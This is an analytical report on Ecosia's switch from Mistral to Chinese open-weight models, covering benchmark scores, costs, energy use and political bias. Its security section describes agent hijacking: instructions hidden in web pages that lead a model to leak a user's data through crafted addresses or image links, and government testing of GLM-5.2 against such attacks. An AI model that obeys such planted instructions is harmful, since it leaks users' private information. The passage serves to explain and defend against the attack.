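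The company often revises the index, and each revision shifts the whole scale. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored 39 in the spring, according to the model directory LabIndex. 송 gives 14 for early October, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析* now puts it at 5. The same model scored lower because the tests had become harder. Scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the index, a limit that some of the coverage ignores.

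The latest big revision of the index lowered the scores of open-weight models most. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that twelve open-weight models lost between 12 and 16 points, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at 58. Tests with private test sets or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. 杨 (2026) explains in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that this is because questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well partly from memory.

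Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drop. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the Chinese models, trails the leaders most on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. Artificial Analysis does not mark either test as private. Open models may also be worse at this kind of work, which has little to do with summarising search results.

### The small models that Ecosia used

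Ecosia reportedly ran Overviews on Mistral Small 3.2 and Chat on Mistral Small 4. Small 3.2 came out in June 2025 and has 24 billion weights. Small 4 has 119 billion weights and came out on 16 March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4*. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that many of its weights are split into blocks and the model activates only a few blocks at a time, so it uses only 6.5 billion weights for each token. The total number of weights determines how much memory a host needs, and the active number largely determines how much computing each token takes.

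On the index as it stood in the spring, Small 3.2 scored 15 and Small 4 scored 27, according to an Artificial Analysis post reproduced in OKX's *Trending topics*. But Small 4 reaches 27 only when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists 18.6 for the faster mode without reasoning, which suits a summary that has to appear within seconds. In that mode, moving Overviews to Small 4 would have raised the score by less than four points, which may be why Ecosia kept Small 3.2.

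The closest Chinese match in size is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported in August that it scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights.

| Model | Released | Weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 24 billion | 15 (spring 2026 version) |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion, 6.5 billion active | 27 with reasoning, 19 without (spring 2026 version) |
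| Qwen 3.8 27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 52 (August 2026 version) |

These scores come from different versions of the index, so the exact differences are not meaningful. The direction is still clear, because the later version is harder. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 at the end of April, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and only 43 in June, after a revision. Qwen would probably have scored higher than 52 on the spring version.

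The gap comes partly from reasoning, which Small 3.2 does not do, and partly from age. Qwen 3.8 27B came out 14 months after Small 3.2 and almost three months after Ecosia announced its move to a European provider. By October, though, Ecosia could have had a far stronger model of about the same size as Small 3.2. It would not necessarily have been cheaper to run than Small 4. Alibaba normally puts the active size in the names of its mixture-of-experts models. Qwen 3.8 27B has no active size in its name, so it probably uses all 27 billion weights for every token, about four times as many as Small 4.

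Melious also offers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which are much larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, over 100 times as many as Small 3.2. If Kroll's engineers compared Kimi K3 with Small 3.2, they learned more about the effect of size than about whether Mistral was behind.

### Was Mistral a year behind?

"A year behind" is a claim about time, and test scores can be turned into time if the release dates are known. For a given score *s*, the lag is:

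lag(*s*) = date the follower first reached *s* − date the leader first reached *s*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used this definition to compare open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag at 51 was 3.4 months. It says nothing about how long GLM would need to catch up with the best closed model of June, which was already further ahead.

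Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, came out on 6 October 2026 and scored 38.4. Kimi K3 scored 43.6 on the same version of the index, and Moonshot had announced it on 16 July, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Mistral's lag at 38.4 is therefore at least 82 days, and could be longer because another Chinese model may have passed that score before Kimi K3.

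The gap is unlikely to be much more than five months. Kimi K2.6 was among the best open models in April, but it scored 43 in June, while GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August on a nearly identical version of the scale. In October, GLM-5.3 scored only 44.8 on the revised scale, where Kimi K2.6 would presumably have scored well below 38. If so, no Chinese open model had reached Large 4's level by the end of April.

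Ecosia, however, was Mistral's customer before Large 4 existed. Until 5 October, the strongest model it could have bought from Mistral was apparently Medium 3.5, which scored 39 in the spring. GLM-4.7 had scored 42 at the start of the year, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, dates its release to 22 December 2025. Medium 3.5 was therefore at least 128 days behind Chinese open models when it came out in April, and by 5 October Mistral's lag had grown to more than nine months.

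Mistral was even further behind American models. If the best closed models were about three months ahead of the open ones in this period, as yaroslavvb's figures suggest, "a year" is about right for what Mistral could offer in September. Kroll's claim therefore fits his experience as a customer well, but it was out of date within days of Politico publishing it, and perhaps already on the day of publication.

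Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and was in a similar position to Ecosia, still chose to work with Mistral. It announced the partnership on 16 September, three weeks before the interview. The announcement emphasised people's choice between AI models more than which model is best.

### Mistral Large 4

According to Mistral's documentation, Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. Some reports give 52 billion because they include the layers that convert text into numbers and back, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. This took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

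In early October the preview was in eighth place among open models, and all seven ahead of it were Chinese:

| Model | Developer | Score (version 4.3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 44.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 43.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Zhipu | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Alibaba | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39.5 |
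| Mistral Large 4 preview | Mistral | 38.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 14 |

송 took these figures from the news site Trending Topics. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* confirms the top score, rounded to 46, and 商傳媒 gives the same version number and a score of 38 for Large 4. In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) called Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China. Although Large 4 ranked eighth, both Qwen models and DeepSeek were within 1.5 points of it. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that MiMo, the leader, was only two weeks old.

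Mistral did better in a blind test that it commissioned. The data company Surge AI had professional annotators rate answers to coding tasks from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 received 4.22, Mistral's Large 4 preview 3.74, GLM-5.3 3.60, Kimi K3 3.59 and GLM-5.2 3.40. Large 4's lead over the newer Chinese models is small. The test also covered only code, so it doesn't help much in predicting how well the model would explain a science topic in German.

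Mistral released the weights on 29 October, after another three weeks of training. In a second blind test by Surge, graders preferred the finished model's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases, to Kimi K3's in 64%, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's in 56%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, its score rose from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3's.

Mistral now calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It bases this partly on a score of 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether maintainers would accept a change, just ahead of 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Artificial Analysis measured 28% for a newer version of the DeepSeek model in its own test setup, and 杨 reports 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The setups may differ, but a lead of 0.4 points is weak support for Mistral's claim. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports the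 more modest claim that Large 4 is the best open model built in the West.

The extra training barely changed the model's overall position. On version 5 of the index, the preview has 25 points and the finished model 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. GLM-5.3 has 32, so it leads by about six points, as it did in early October. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46, which would put it far ahead of every other open model. Its weights were still unpublished when version 5 came out, and Moonshot had promised them by 4 November, so it cannot have caused the improvement Kroll described in early October.

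### What a search assistant needs

The most important quality of a search summary is that it makes only claims the pages support. Only one of the nine tests in version 5 asks for free-form answers based on a supplied document, and it counts for 5% of the score. Another 5% rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know something, which matters more when Chat answers without web results. Artificial Analysis removed an older test, AA-LCR, which required models to combine information from several long documents.

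The AA-LCR results are still the most relevant available. Small 4 answered 44.7% of the questions correctly with reasoning, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), and 21.3% without it. GLM-5.2 scored 71%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). If Ecosia switched to one of the larger Chinese models, these results fit Kroll's impression that quality improved. The test probably exaggerates the difference for Ecosia's purposes, because it uses documents far longer than a handful of search results, and small models tend to struggle most with long texts.

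Small 4 also followed detailed instructions less reliably without reasoning, scoring 32.8% on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 48.2% with reasoning. An Overview needs a set length and links in the right places, so users would see such mistakes even when the facts were correct.

The index is also mainly in English, while most of the countries Ecosia has written about in connection with its new search index speak other languages. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately. Mistral says that a significant share of Large 4's training data was multilingual, covering more than 160 languages and every official EU language. That is a reason to expect decent Czech or Portuguese, but it doesn't show how well the model writes. European origin doesn't guarantee good results on European subjects either. Trabucchi reports in *European AI and the propaganda test* that a Mistral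 model came 47th out of 60 in an Estonian test of resistance to Russian propaganda.

The small Mistral models' greatest strength is speed. Without reasoning, Small 4 begins its answer after 1.59 seconds on average and then writes 145 tokens per second, so a 400-token answer takes less than three more seconds. MiMo-V2.6-Pro writes 51 tokens per second and would need about eight seconds to write the same answer. Medium 3.5 takes 25 seconds to begin, presumably spending most of that time reasoning, and few people would wait that long for a summary when the ordinary results are already on the screen. These figures were measured on particular hosts under ordinary conditions and may not hold when a server is overloaded.

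Ecosia could settle the question of quality quite cheaply by giving Small 4 and the new models the same few hundred real queries, in German, French and English, with the same search results. People would then check every sentence of the answers against the sources without knowing which model wrote it. Ecosia may well have done something like this before it switched, but it has not said so.

### The price of one answer

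Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model can process the whole prompt largely in parallel but has to produce its answer one token at a time. The cost of an answer is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A question with web results might need 3,000 input tokens and a 400-token answer. On 7 October, Mistral charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for Small 4, according to MapleHill Labs' *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At those prices, the input would cost $0.00045 and the output $0.00024, for a total of $0.00069, or about 0.07 cents.

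The table gives the same calculation for other models. The last column adds 2,000 output tokens for reasoning, which hosts generally bill even if users never see it. The prices for the two GLM models are Zhipu's own, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* and *GLM-5.3 (max)*. European hosts may charge more or less.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One answer | One answer with reasoning |
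|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.15 / $0.50 | 0.065 cents | 0.165 cents |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | 0.069 cents | 0.189 cents |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.68 / $2.09 | 0.288 cents | 0.706 cents |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 / $4.40 | 0.596 cents | 1.476 cents |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 / $7.50 | 0.750 cents | 2.250 cents |

At these prices, moving from Small 4 to GLM-5.3 Flash saves 6%, and moving to GLM-5.3 makes each answer more than eight times as expensive, so neither would halve the cost. A company using Medium 3.5 would save over 90% by moving to GLM-5.3 Flash, but Ecosia's help page reportedly listed the small models.

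The table also makes it harder to believe that quality rose and costs halved in the same step. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 41.8 points with reasoning, and in August it produced 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 64 million for models of similar price. The price of 0.065 cents is for an answer without reasoning. In that mode the model would probably score much lower, as Small 4 does, so Ecosia probably can't get the quality in the ranking at the price in the third column.

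### How Ecosia could still have halved its costs

The simplest way to lower the cost per answer would be to use less reasoning. If Ecosia had switched from Small 4 with reasoning to GLM-5.3 Flash without it, the cost per answer would have fallen by about two thirds, from 0.189 to 0.065 cents. If it had switched from Small 4 without reasoning to GLM-5.3 Flash with it, the cost would have risen from 0.069 to 0.165 cents, even though the new model has a lower price per token. A new version of a model can also cost more to run at a similar price per token. Zhipu charged about the same per token for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, but the newer model used 43,000 output tokens per index task instead of 26,000.

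Ecosia says it chooses between models by type of query, so even a small share of difficult questions can cancel out the saving on the easy ones. If GLM-5.3 Flash handled 90% of the questions and GLM-5.3 the hardest 10%, both without reasoning, the average answer would cost 0.118 cents, 71% more than using Small 4 for everything.

Another possibility is competition between hosts, since companies selling the same open-weight model have a reason to undercut each other. To bring an answer from GLM-5.3 Flash down to half the price of one from Small 4, a host would have to charge 47% less than Zhipu does. That would be hard for a European company, which may pay more for electricity and has to leave a margin for Melious. If the host charged 50% more than Zhipu, the answer would cost about 40% more than one from Small 4.

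This sort of competition is more limited for Large 4. Anyone may download the weights, but a company needs a commercial licence from Mistral to sell access to the model, as Maier points out. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has an MIT licence, which places no such condition on hosts.

Caching could also reduce the bill. If a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the host can reuse its stored calculations for that part and charge less for it. The discount is 83% for GLM-5.3 Flash at Zhipu and about 90% for Large 4 at Mistral. If 1,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are Ecosia's standing instructions, which are the same for every user, an answer from GLM-5.3 Flash costs 0.053 cents, 24% less than one from Small 4 without caching. If Mistral also offered the 90% discount on Small 4 and Ecosia used it, an answer from Small 4 would cost 0.056 cents, and GLM-5.3 Flash would lose most of its price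 advantage.

Caching saves more in long conversations, because each new question is sent with the earlier ones. With 10,000 input tokens, of which 9,000 are stored, caching cuts the cost of an answer from GLM-5.3 Flash by about two thirds, from 0.170 cents to 0.058. But the stored calculations are on one host's servers, so if Melious' router sends the next question to a different host, Ecosia pays the full price for the whole conversation. Spreading requests over several hosts therefore reduces the savings, unless the router keeps each conversation on the same host.

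Ecosia may also have paid more or less than the list price. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and guaranteed capacity usually costs extra. So Kroll's "half" could be correct under a contract that only the two companies have seen.

### Cost per benchmark task

Artificial Analysis also publishes the average cost per task of running a model through its index, which reflects both the number of tokens the model uses and their price. In early October, Mistral's flagship, Large 4, cost $1.13 per task, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two of the strongest models associated with Ecosia's new supplier, cost about $2 each, according to 송. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) nevertheless called the cost of inference Large 4's biggest flaw. There is some support for this view, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better than Large 4 for $0.27 per task, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did much better for $0.13.

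Caching is a major reason for MiMo's low figure. In tasks with many steps, a model has to process the same growing history again at each step. Medium 3.5 used 53 input tokens for every output token, compared with 7.5 in the search example. Xiaomi discounts cached input by 99%, so the repetition adds very little to the cost. Without caching, a single search answer from MiMo would cost 0.165 cents, which is less than Large 4 but more than twice as much as Small 4. MiMo was almost nine times cheaper than Large 4 on the index but would be less than twice as cheap for this search answer, so Ecosia can't infer its own costs from the benchmark figures.

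Large 4 has probably become cheaper to use since then. Mistral says the finished model uses 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench than the preview, and 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on a set of coding tests.

### How much money was at stake

At Small 4's prices, Ecosia's AI would not have cost much. The 500,000 summaries a day that it once bought from Exa would cost about $345 a day, or a little over $10,000 a month. Halving that would save about $5,000 a month, roughly 0.1% of the €4.04 million monthly income that Ecosia reported in October. With GLM-5.3, the same number of answers would cost almost $90,000 a month.

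Ecosia's traffic may have grown a lot since the Exa contract, and Chat's longer conversations and "Think Longer" mode use many more tokens per answer. At ten times the volume, the saving would be $50,000 a month, which is worth having for a company that gives its profits to climate action. But if Ecosia used Small 3.2 and Small 4 at close to list prices, cost was probably a smaller reason for leaving Mistral than the failed requests and answer quality.

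## Nuclear power and the energy use of the models

Kroll doubted whether France's large share of nuclear power suited Ecosia's environmental goals, an objection to the type of power rather than its CO2 emissions. Olcina (2026), in *« Nous sommes déçus de Mistral »*, uses stronger wording, saying that Kroll singled out nuclear energy for criticism. Neither 송 nor 杨 reports any claim that French electricity causes more emissions than the alternatives.

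The French replies were mostly about carbon. Cadot's jibe in Numerama about Germany's energy mix relies on readers thinking of German coal and gas. Atlantico's *Mistral, Ecosia et la souveraineté numérique européenne, une fracture franco-allemande exposée* (2026) added that Ecosia was moving to Chinese models whose carbon record was far from exemplary. Ecosia and its critics were therefore partly arguing about different things: the acceptability of nuclear power, which is a question of values and risk, and the CO2 emitted to produce an answer, which can be estimated.

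### Is nuclear power acceptable?

Germany switched off its last reactor in 2023, and its government still defends the decision. *Germany won’t return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (Thurau, 2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called some EU countries' exit from nuclear power a "strategic mistake" at a nuclear summit near Paris in March 2026, where she also announced new EU financial support for nuclear plants. Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, objected the same day. In the *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (Bundesumweltministerium, 2026), he called nuclear power a high-risk technology that still depended on state money after 75 years, although better alternatives had long existed.

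For the same summit, the French government argued on France Diplomatie, its foreign ministry's website, that Europe needs nuclear power alongside renewables because it is low in carbon and operators can adjust its output to demand. Schneider's points about risk and subsidies don't contradict this. Ecosia can accept that reactors emit very little CO2 and still reject them because of accidents, waste or cost.

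Avoiding nuclear power consistently would be hard, though. Finland gets roughly 40% of its electricity from nuclear power and Sweden roughly 30%. Of the ten locations that Melious documents for its hosts, three are in Finland, two in France and one in Sweden. If Ecosia avoided countries with reactors, it would be left with Germany, Italy and Ireland, and it prefers not to use Ireland for legal reasons. Even then, some nuclear power would reach the servers, because Germany and Italy import electricity from France.

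### How much CO2 one answer causes

The emissions from running a model depend on three things:

emissions = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, a data centre uses another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour of computing. Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

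Melious' *Inference API* shows a sample answer that used 0.57 watt-hours. This figure should already include the overhead, since Melious says it uses each host's PUE to calculate the energy. If the PUE was 1.2, the computers themselves used 0.475 watt-hours. On the German grid, the answer would cause:

0.000475 kWh × 1.2 × 345 g/kWh = 0.197 g

The table shows the same calculation for four countries. The intensities are approximate values for 2024 from the energy think tank Ember and include emissions from building power plants and supplying fuel. The last column is for an assumed 500,000 answers a day, the number of summaries Ecosia once bought from Exa.

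| Grid | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | One answer | One year of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 35 | 0.020 g | 3.6 tonnes |
| France | 45 | 0.026 g | 4.7 tonnes |
| Finland | 70 | 0.040 g | 7.3 tonnes |
| Germany | 345 | 0.197 g | 36 tonnes |

Cadot is right about carbon, since the same answer causes almost eight times as much CO2 in Germany as in France. Official national figures show an even wider gap because they count only what power plants emit while generating electricity. For 2024, the French grid operator RTE reported about 21 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the German environment agency reported 363.

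At this volume, however, the difference between an all-French and an all-German service is about 31 tonnes a year, which is little for a company with 20 million users. Ecosia's real traffic may be several times higher, and long chats use more energy than summaries, but even ten times the energy use would raise the difference to about 310 tonnes.

A grid's carbon intensity can also differ greatly from its annual average. Melious gives 0.33 grams of CO2 for its sample answer and the Netherlands as its location, which works out at about 580 grams per kilowatt-hour, far above the Dutch annual average. The numbers may be purely illustrative, or they could come from an hour with little wind or sun, since Melious uses the grid's carbon intensity at the time of the request. Germany's grid can be fairly clean on a sunny afternoon and very dirty on a still winter evening, so the time of day can matter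 as well as the country.

### Whether Ecosia has left the French grid

Melious' hosts include OVHcloud in Roubaix and Scaleway in Paris, so Ecosia's answers may still run on French nuclear power unless Ecosia has asked Melious to exclude France. Ecosia does not say on its help page whether it has. On that page, it lists performance, energy efficiency and the level of renewable energy among its criteria for choosing models, but does not mention French electricity or nuclear power.

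The renewable criterion does fit Kroll's complaint, because nuclear power is low-carbon but not renewable. Renewables supply well over half of Germany's electricity and a little more than a quarter of France's. By this measure, a German host on ordinary grid power ranks above a French one, even though generating its answers emits far more CO2.

Melious' router takes account of carbon intensity, so its "eco" setting makes a request more likely to go to Paris or Roubaix than to Frankfurt or Munich if price and speed are similar. Choosing that setting could therefore increase Ecosia's use of the nuclear electricity that Kroll complained about.

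It is also uncertain how much French electricity Ecosia used as Mistral's customer. Mistral has its own data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and has announced another in Borlänge, Sweden. It has also rented servers from cloud companies. Ecosia's help page says that chat requests go to Mistral but does not name the data centre that handles them. Kroll may know the location from the contract, or he may have assumed that a French company's servers run on French power.

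### How a larger model can cancel out a cleaner grid

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of country. To produce one token, the hardware fetches every active weight from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with it, so the energy per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of active weights. The total number of weights matters too, because a very large model occupies many graphics cards, which draw power even when few people are using them. A busy host wastes less energy because it can process many users' requests each time it reads the weights.

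If everything else stays the same, a switch changes emissions by this factor:

(new active weights ÷ old) × (new output tokens ÷ old) × (new carbon intensity ÷ old)

Moving from France to Sweden lowers the carbon intensity by 22%, but a model that uses 29% more energy per answer cancels that gain. The differences between the models are much larger. Mistral Small 4 uses 6.5 billion active weights, while Qwen 3.8 27B probably uses all 27 billion. The table also includes a hypothetical large model with 40 billion active weights, somewhat fewer than Mistral Large 4 uses. It gives emissions relative to a 400-token answer from Small 4 in France, and the last column adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

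| Model and grid | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, France | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, Sweden | 3.2 | 19 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, France | 3.7 | Not available |
| Large model, Sweden | 4.8 | 29 |
| Mistral Small 4, Germany | 7.7 | 46 |
| Large model, Germany | 47 | 283 |

The real differences are probably smaller, because part of a server's electricity use doesn't depend on the model, and reasoning lengthens the answer but not the prompt. Even so, if Ecosia moved Chat from Small 4 in France to a large Chinese model, no grid in the table would be clean enough to make up for the extra computing.

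For Overviews, the result could be different. Small 3.2 uses all of its 24 billion weights for every token, so Qwen 3.8 27B would need only about an eighth more energy, and on the Swedish grid its emissions would be slightly lower. Ecosia could save far more by moving Overviews to another Mistral model, Small 4. A large French model uses as much electricity as a Chinese one with the same number of active weights, on the same hardware and with equally long answers.

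Ecosia's policy of using small models is sensible on these figures but hard to reconcile with its use of Kimi, whose recent versions are among the largest open-weight models. Ecosia might send Kimi only the hardest questions, but these are the most likely to need long reasoning. If 5% of answers came from the large model in Sweden with reasoning and the rest from Small 4 in France without it, that 5% would cause about 60% of the emissions.

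### EcoLogits and Mistral's life-cycle study

Ecosia estimates the impact of each request with EcoLogits, an open-source method for calculating the footprint of generative AI. The method follows the ISO 14044 standard for life-cycle assessment and covers greenhouse gases, raw material use, primary energy and water.

EcoLogits estimates energy use from the model's size and the length of the answer, rather than measuring it in the data centre. It adds the data centre's overhead and multiplies the result by the carbon intensity of the local grid. It also assigns each request a small share of the impact of making the hardware. The size of closed models such as GPT-4.1 mini must be guessed, which can make the estimate wrong by a large factor. The size of open-weight models is public, so Ecosia's estimates should have become more reliable when it left OpenAI. Switching from Mistral's models to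 Chinese ones brings no further improvement of this kind, because both are open-weight.

Ecosia acknowledges that the estimate leaves out training, networks and the user's device. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 0.25 watt-hours while its owner reads an answer for half a minute, nearly half the energy used to produce Melious' sample answer. Leaving out devices and networks makes the total too low, but it does not distort a comparison between Mistral and Qwen, because the laptop would use the same amount whichever model supplied the answer.

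Training does differ between developers, and Mistral included it in a life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2, released in July 2025 and prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Training the model and running it for 18 months had produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Generating one 400-token answer produced 1.14 grams and used 45 millilitres of water, not counting the user's device.

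Large 2 is now obsolete, and Ecosia's models are much smaller. Large 2 used all of its 123 billion weights for every token, about 19 times as many as Small 4 uses. If emissions fall in proportion, generating an answer with Small 4 would emit around 0.06 grams, more than twice the French figure in the first table. Part of the difference probably comes from the electricity and hardware included in Mistral's figure. On the French grid, 1.14 grams would correspond to 25 watt-hours, which is implausible for one short answer, so the study must have included dirtier electricity, server manufacturing, or both.

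The study is still useful for judging Atlantico's remark about Chinese models. Training in China probably causes more CO2 per kilowatt-hour than training in France, because China still burns a lot of coal. Ecosia cites no comparable study for Qwen, GLM or Kimi, so readers can't calculate the difference from its pages. The training emissions have already happened, so an extra question from an Ecosia user adds to them only if wider use encourages the developers to train more models. That encouragement is weak when a company downloads the weights for free, and somewhat stronger when it pays the developer, as Ecosia did with Mistral.

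### Solar power and offsets

Ecosia's claim in May that it produces more renewable electricity than its AI consumes is plausible. 500,000 answers a day at 0.57 watt-hours each use about 104 megawatt-hours a year. In Germany, solar panels with a peak output of around 100 kilowatts, enough to cover the roof of a large supermarket, produce about that much. Ten times the traffic would require only a small solar park.

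The investment helps if the panels would not otherwise exist, because their output replaces some electricity from coal or gas. But the servers still run on whatever the local grid supplies, including at night, when the panels produce nothing.

Ecosia is more specific about any models it hosts itself, which it promises to run on servers powered by renewable energy. The promise does not cover models it reaches through Melious. "Powered by renewable energy" could mean that the host has a contract with a particular wind farm, or that it buys certificates for renewable electricity generated at another time and place. Certificates change how the host reports its emissions, but may not lead anyone to build a new wind turbine.

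Offsets are even weaker evidence about the power supply. If Melious pays for a project that avoids or removes a tonne of CO2 elsewhere, the electricity used to answer its customers doesn't change. The payment may do some good, depending on whether the project would have gone ahead anyway and how long the carbon stays out of the air. Melious' records of energy use, PUE and location for each answer are more informative. If Ecosia published monthly totals from them, its users could see how many of their answers came from France and how much CO2 they caused.

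## Political bias, security and legal duties with Chinese models

Using a Chinese model carries three risks: users' data could reach the developer, the model could give politically biased answers on topics such as Taiwan, and it could behave unsafely in situations nobody has tested. European hosting largely keeps the data away from the developer, but it doesn't reduce bias or unsafe behaviour, because the host runs the same weights that the developer trained.

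### Can a self-hosted model "phone home"?

Ecosia is right that the weights themselves can't send data anywhere, but the software that runs them can.

The host still has to be careful when loading a model, because some older file formats can contain executable code, and some developers publish small programs alongside the weights that the host's software may run. A careful host uses a format that stores only numbers, reads any extra code before running it and blocks outgoing connections from its inference servers. With Melious, Ecosia would have to rely on each host to do this.

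Tools and web access give data a different route out. A model with a browsing tool writes a web address, which can contain data, and other software opens it. If someone uploaded a doctor's letter to AI Chat and asked about a medicine, the model could write an address that included the diagnosis. When the software opened that address, the website's owner would receive the diagnosis. The same could happen if the model put the address in its answer as an image link, because browsers usually load images automatically.

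That website would more likely belong to a criminal than to Alibaba. In agent hijacking, attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents, hoping a model will follow them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2 for this weakness in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff ran the downloaded weights on their own servers and gave the model a simulated workplace with emails, a calendar and documents. They chose the strongest of 31 published attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. When CAISI's software adapted its attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

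A hijacked search assistant could do less damage than one with access to a mailbox. The risk depends largely on how Ecosia built Web Source mode. Staan may find the pages and pass their text to the model, in which case the model never chooses which web address to open. If the model can open any address, Ecosia needs to restrict it to pages from the search results.

### How Chinese content rules shape the weights

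Before offering a model to the public in China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the filing includes the company's guidelines for labelling and vetting training data, its test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that trigger an incomplete answer. Under rules from 2023, the training data and the model's answers must stay within what the Communist Party considers accurate.

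The regulator's safety criteria are secret, but a standards committee under its authority has published sample test questions. One, listed under separatism, is how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. A developer that wants approval has good reason to train its model to treat such a question as dangerous.

Developers can censor a model by removing unwanted pages from its training data, or by training it on examples of refusing a question or giving the official position. Both methods affect the weights, so a European host downloads the effects along with the model. Developers can also put a keyword filter in front of the model, but that filter stays on their servers. A European copy may therefore answer some questions that the developer's chatbot blocks.

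Much of the censorship in at least one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, seems to be in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's restrictions persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers could hardly explain.

Removing the refusals does not solve the problem either. Some developers have released "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek, with weights altered to stop the model from refusing. Colville and colleagues report that these versions still gave answers in line with official guidance. A model that has learned a false account of an event will repeat it more readily once it no longer refuses the question.

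### Tests of Chinese models outside China

The test closest to Ecosia's plan used OVHcloud, one of Melious' hosts. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports on 4,409 answers collected in late October, in French, English and Chinese, on subjects sensitive for the Chinese government, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, running on OVHcloud, repeated the official position or refused to answer about two times in three, with a rate of 77% in English and 44% in French. In one answer, it called 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre, "a normal date in the calendar". Scaleway and IONOS, which also supply Melious, offer the same model.

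Zhipu's GLM did so in 47% of its English answers and 64% of its Chinese ones. Mistral sells access to GLM alongside its own models, so a Mistral customer can still use Chinese AI. Mendès France accessed GLM this way.

Mistral's own models had trouble mainly in Chinese. Mistral Medium denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 Chinese answers, but in none of ten answers in French and English. American models did so in 2 of 138. One likely cause is training on Chinese-language web pages that censors had already filtered. Such bias can also spread when one model generates training data for another. DeepSeek generated some of the safety training data for Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state. Amália answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings. EuroLLM, the European model it was built on, never answered "no".

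These questions were meant to provoke, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary searches. If one in a thousand of Ecosia's answers dealt with such subjects, 500,000 answers a day would include 500 of them. At the rates for Qwen 3.5, 220 to 385 of those would be slanted or refused. The models also apparently answered without search results, which Ecosia's Overviews draw on.

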